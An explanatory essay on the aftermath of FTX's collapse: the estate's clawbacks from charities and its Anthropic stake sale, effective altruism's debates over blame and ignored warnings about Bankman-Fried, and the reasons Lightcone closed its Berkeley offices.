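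The FTX estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and tried to recover the largest first. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. Its lawyers had decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. They did not publish a cutoff, and many people with grants under $50,000 received demand letters anyway.

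These people had to wait until November 2024, when the estate's two-year deadline for filing clawback claims passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter did not extend it. Grantees abroad might still face claims under their own countries' laws, although one in New Zealand doubted that the estate would hire lawyers there to recover a small grant. Another person gave their entire grant to charities that help people in poor countries, though it was probably too small for the estate to pursue.

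The estate collected more than 12 times as much from selling part of FTX's stake in Anthropic as it had from the 50 or so nonprofits. The AI boom had made Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment much more valuable, and in 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of it for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse*.

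FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024) forecast that customers would recover between 118% and 142% of their claims, partly because of that sale. ARC had said that it might keep its grant if customers were repaid in full, but it returned the money that year. The percentages are based on the value of each customer's account in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were low, so a customer who had owned bitcoin got its old price in dollars and missed most of the rise that followed.

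## What did people conclude about their community, and why did the Lightcone Offices close?

While the FTX estate tried to recover money, people on LessWrong and the EA Forum argued over who was to blame. The argument began before anyone outside FTX knew what had happened to customers' deposits. On 10 November, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* only that FTX appeared to be in serious trouble. Three days later he added that fraud was very likely and that he was furious. On 18 November he explained in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* that he would put off judging what had gone wrong because he thought waiting would improve the discussion. *In defense of SBF* objected that the community had turned on Bankman-Fried in less than a week.

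### Was FTX alone to blame?

Eliezer Yudkowsky blamed FTX itself in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022). He thought effective altruists were overrating their own importance. FTX had agreed to pay $210 million to put its name on an e-sports team, more than the $140 million or so that he believed it had given to effective altruism. The best account he had read attributed the collapse to failed trades, poor accounting, stimulants and reckless spending, and did not list effective altruism as a cause. He compared the movement to the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik, whose books Caroline Ellison had reviewed online, and argued that nobody would blame Novik if a fan who ran a trading firm misused its customers' money.

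This is a good answer to people who felt guilty without ever having met Bankman-Fried, but it is less convincing for the movement's leaders. FTX's donations show how much it spent on effective altruism, but not how much effective altruism helped FTX. MacAskill conceded in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and said he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud."

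### Did the movement's ideas make fraud likelier?

Others suspected naive consequentialism, the habit of breaking ordinary moral rules whenever the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *We must be very clear* (2022) that even someone who cares only about results should refuse to commit fraud. He described himself as "about as hardcore of a total utilitarian as it is possible to be", meaning he judged actions by the total wellbeing they produce.

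Hubinger's first reason was that people easily convince themselves that taking money or power would benefit everyone, so they should distrust any calculation that supports doing so. Even someone who felt sure should worry if others did not clearly agree. His second reason was that a person who credibly promises never to commit fraud gains others' trust, which makes cooperation possible. One reader replied that trust is valuable but not infinitely valuable, and "a few billion is quite a lot." This is a fair objection to the second reason, but it does little to weaken the first, because the temptation to fool oneself grows with the amount of money involved.

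John Halstead, another forum user, found a mistake in Bankman-Fried's reasoning about risk. Bankman-Fried seemed to think that altruists should take big risks because the worst they could do was end up with nothing. But a failed bet could also make things worse, as it had for FTX's customers.

It is harder to say whether this kind of reasoning led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud. In a comment on the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues, John Maxwell pointed to interviews in which Bankman-Fried had accepted some startling utilitarian conclusions, which Maxwell believed effective altruists would have found acceptable at the time. Naia Bouscal, who had worked for Bankman-Fried at Alameda, saw in him "an inclination to see the ends as justifying the means" but did not think he got it from effective altruism. Bouscal suspected that he cared more about power than about doing good, but told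 readers to give this impression hardly any weight.

MacAskill cited passages in which he and others had warned against such reasoning years earlier. These show that the movement's best-known writers rejected it, though not that their readers did. Karnofsky had written one of the warnings, about the dangers of trying to maximise anything, and the collapse made him more worried. In comments gathered in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* (2023), he said he would now make that piece less reassuring. He also wanted to write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism," since he doubted that people would change their values just because he asked them to.

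### What did people know after the 2018 walkout?

In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that the movement's leaders had heard from 2018 on that Bankman-Fried was unethical and negligent as Alameda's chief executive. At least three people had cautioned MacAskill personally. After the collapse, MacAskill said he had trusted Bankman-Fried, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

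The warnings came from a dispute in early 2018, when about half of Alameda's employees quit. FTX did not exist yet, so none of them could have known that it would misuse deposits. Former staff disagreed about what had happened, many of them in public under Beckstead's letter.

Kerry Vaughan, a former manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the fullest accusation there. He had not worked at Alameda and relied on friends who had. Vaughan said Bankman-Fried took extreme risks and failed to keep investors' money separate from Alameda's own. He also said Bankman-Fried registered the firm in his own name alone, despite an agreement to share it, and then used his legal ownership to deny departing colleagues their stakes. Vaughan was confident that Beckstead and MacAskill had known about the broken agreement.

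An anonymous former employee called this account inaccurate, particularly the part about the stakes. Bouscal, who confirmed from a private joke that the person had worked there, thought the part about the stakes was "overstated but not fundamentally inaccurate." As Bouscal understood it, senior staff had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but he bought them out instead, and being the sole legal owner gave him a much stronger bargaining position.

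In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, Ben West (2023) described a better experience. He had left Alameda after about three months, before signing anything about his stake, and the firm paid him the stake's full value in cash. TIME had quoted someone who said Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy people who challenged him, but West had told job applicants not to join Alameda, and Bankman-Fried had not minded.

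They also disagreed about why so few former staff had spoken up. Vaughan said most had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay. West, the anonymous employee and a third person, who had helped negotiate the severance, said their own agreements did not stop them from criticising the firm. Bouscal, one of Vaughan's sources for the claim, later admitted to probably misremembering.

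West and Bouscal agreed more about the accounting, which both said was bad. Bouscal recalled that Alameda had earned $10 million to $30 million from a gap between Japanese and foreign bitcoin prices and then lost nearly all of it. Some transfers went missing without anyone noticing, and the money had lost about 90% of its value by the time it was found. Bouscal was writing from memory and warned that the details could be substantially wrong.

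It is unclear how many leaders heard all this. Yudkowsky asked around in 2021 and learned only that the split had been bitter and the people who left felt cheated. This surprised Habryka because almost everyone he had spoken to told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. His sources seemed afraid of retribution and asked for confidentiality. Nobody he talked to expected large-scale fraud. He thought the people promoting Bankman-Fried were mostly in Britain, in a part of the movement he had little contact with. That may be why his warnings and their praise circulated at the same time.

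Habryka thought MacAskill had made a serious mistake by endorsing Bankman-Fried so strongly after very likely hearing the concerns. Another reader did not think the evidence was strong enough to single anyone out.

In *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, recalled that a friend told him stories about Alameda in late 2020. They were bad enough that Soares offered his support if the friend went public. The friend had already told several people, without effect, and declined. When the friend asked whether it would be good for Bankman-Fried to become very successful, Soares said it probably would. He wrote that he had taken this as a question about Bankman-Fried's motives, which he thought were good, and had overlooked the harm someone with good motives might do along the way.

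A few days before the bankruptcy, a cryptocurrency trader asked Soares whether Bankman-Fried had stolen FTX customers' money. Soares said he would be quite surprised. He had heard more than most people in Berkeley, so the warnings probably did not make the fraud predictable. But they were a good reason not to present Bankman-Fried as a model for the movement. Soares thought a public account of Alameda's early days might have damaged Bankman-Fried's reputation and somewhat reduced the number of victims.

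### Governance and dependence on a donor

In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within* (2022), James Fodor argued that the collapse was part of a pattern of weak governance dating from the movement's beginnings. He had no inside knowledge of FTX. West also wanted better procedures, and preferred checks that an organisation runs by default to checks that depend on someone noticing a warning sign.

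Some readers doubted that checks would have helped, since the investment firms Sequoia and SoftBank had backed FTX. Others replied that such firms often put money into dubious crypto projects. A charity could still have learned something useful without finding the fraud. One reader of West's post found that FTX's auditors had not examined its internal controls, and a grantee could have asked about that before relying on FTX for the next year's salaries.

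Grantees also had a reason not to ask questions. In a comment under Beckstead's letter, Habryka said he had taken money from someone he considered dishonest because he wanted to leave more of the better donors' money for others and expected FTX to give Lightcone more freedom. In retrospect, he thought the grants had made recipients, including him, less willing to criticise FTX. When someone asked Ozzie Gooen, another forum user, what should happen to leaders who had been negligent, Gooen replied that they were near the top of the structure that funded him. He compared the question to being asked to write publicly about his boss.

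Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested that groups should state their reservations about a donor when they accept a grant. MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, and he did not think this had hurt its chances of getting more funding. Geoffrey Miller thought few donors would put up with it. MIRI's experience is weak evidence of how Bankman-Fried would have reacted, since people who knew him described him to Habryka as vindictive.

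Karnofsky had also been concerned about FTX, but had thought it was outside his responsibility because Open Philanthropy had no formal tie to the company. He regretted that. FTX's apparent success had also encouraged him to be less cautious himself. He considered "EA community building", the work of drawing people into the movement and supporting them, less valuable than before, because one of its biggest successes had turned out to be a source of harm. This affected how Open Philanthropy ranked its grants.

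Some people withdrew from effective altruism. One reader of Karnofsky's comments had been stepping back for months, and knew others who had too, partly because so few leaders would discuss reforms in public. Some leaders had legal reasons for keeping quiet. A person who replied to Soares wanted to publish what they had known, but was waiting for the bankruptcy case to end.

### The Lightcone Offices

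Lightcone also withdrew. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace announced in January 2023 that they were closing its shared workspace, and they published their reasons that March in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

FAR AI, AI Impacts and a start-up called Encultured used the Lightcone Offices as their main offices. Independent researchers also worked there, as did SERI MATS participants, who came for about two and a half months at a time. Lightcone rented the rooms from WeWork and paid for food and drink. More than 100 people had roughly permanent access, and Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 had used the offices in all, including guests and partygoers.

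Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other users about the closure. On 26 January he told everyone that the offices would close after 24 March, which he thought was late enough not to disrupt any SERI MATS mentorships. He offered to introduce people to WeWork, where they could rent their own rooms for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, and asked anyone in difficulty to talk to Lightcone.

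Habryka had started the offices assuming that the people working on AI safety were roughly on track, so helping them grow would help the world. He began to doubt this before FTX failed, and in October 2022 he wrote a long list of worries, many of them about speeding up AI development. He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, would make unsafe systems look safe and produce profitable products that attracted more investment. He also thought that warnings about powerful AI had made more people want to build it.

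Some of his worries were about Berkeley itself. Researchers had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from it. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices. He also suspected that some of his arguments were rationalisations of his dislike for how professional the community had become.

The collapse of FTX then greatly reduced his trust in the people he had been supporting. He did not think FTX had treated honesty very differently from the rest of them. People who worried about AI had also helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said he was only slightly better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than of FTX's. By January he thought his work was likely enough to be harmful that he could not justify continuing it.

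This argument is stronger against supporting everyone than against supporting the offices' main tenants. None of them was competing to build the most capable model, so any harm they did would have been indirect, through their ideas or through people who later joined the large AI companies.

Pace had practical objections. He wanted to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, and ideally half, but that was hard while Lightcone was also running the hotel. He had hoped people would invest in one another and start new projects together, but few did unless they already had a long history together. He thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to choose whom to support than giving SERI MATS participants desks for months.

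He also disliked the careerism he saw. One user could not tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were trying to work out how to get rewarded. Pace thought he was partly responsible. In the previous year he had mostly chosen members by their standing in the community. Major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX counted towards that standing, so an FTX grant could help someone get a desk.

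### Did Lightcone close the offices to save money?

The closure could look like a financial decision, because Lightcone was short of money by early 2023 and FTX had helped pay for the offices. Each month, rent cost $70,000, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. With $75,000 a year of staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year, or at most $14,000 for each person with lasting access. One reader arrived at $2.22 million by mistakenly counting the annual staff cost every month.

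The total cost was higher because Lightcone had rented a second floor for five or six months. Habryka estimated it at closer to $3 million since August 2021, plus furniture. One reader subtracted $3 million for the offices from Lightcone's 2022 income and got $6.5 million, without counting a construction loan. If the $3 million covered all the months since the offices opened, this overstates their cost in 2022. In Lightcone's accounts for the year before June 2023, the offices and some housing made up about a fifth of spending.

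Lightcone could have saved money without giving up the offices. Habryka thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because WeWork let Lightcone leave at short notice. An ordinary lease for similar rooms might have saved around $280,000 a year. Lightcone also dropped a plan to move everyone into the Rose Garden Inn, perhaps partly because it could not rent out rooms filled with researchers. But Habryka had doubts before money became short, and the reasons he and Pace gave for wanting a break would have applied to a cheaper office too. The shortage probably made the decision to close easier and may have brought it forward.

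By early 2025 Lightcone was putting much of its effort into Lighthaven, the campus it had made from the hotel. A reader asked whether this was just a more lavish version of the offices that Lightcone had feared were harmful. Lightcone replied that it now charged for most things, which made people less inclined to flatter it. Lighthaven mainly hosted events, many for people from outside the community, and had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. The team regretted whom it had supported, but it had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant. In a January 2023 message, Pace had already described something similar to Lighthaven, an "ongoing festival" of workshops and retreats with perhaps a small office attached.

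These changes deal with most of Pace's complaints. They do less about Habryka's fear of speeding up AI, because people can meet a future employer or co-founder at a conference as easily as in a shared office.
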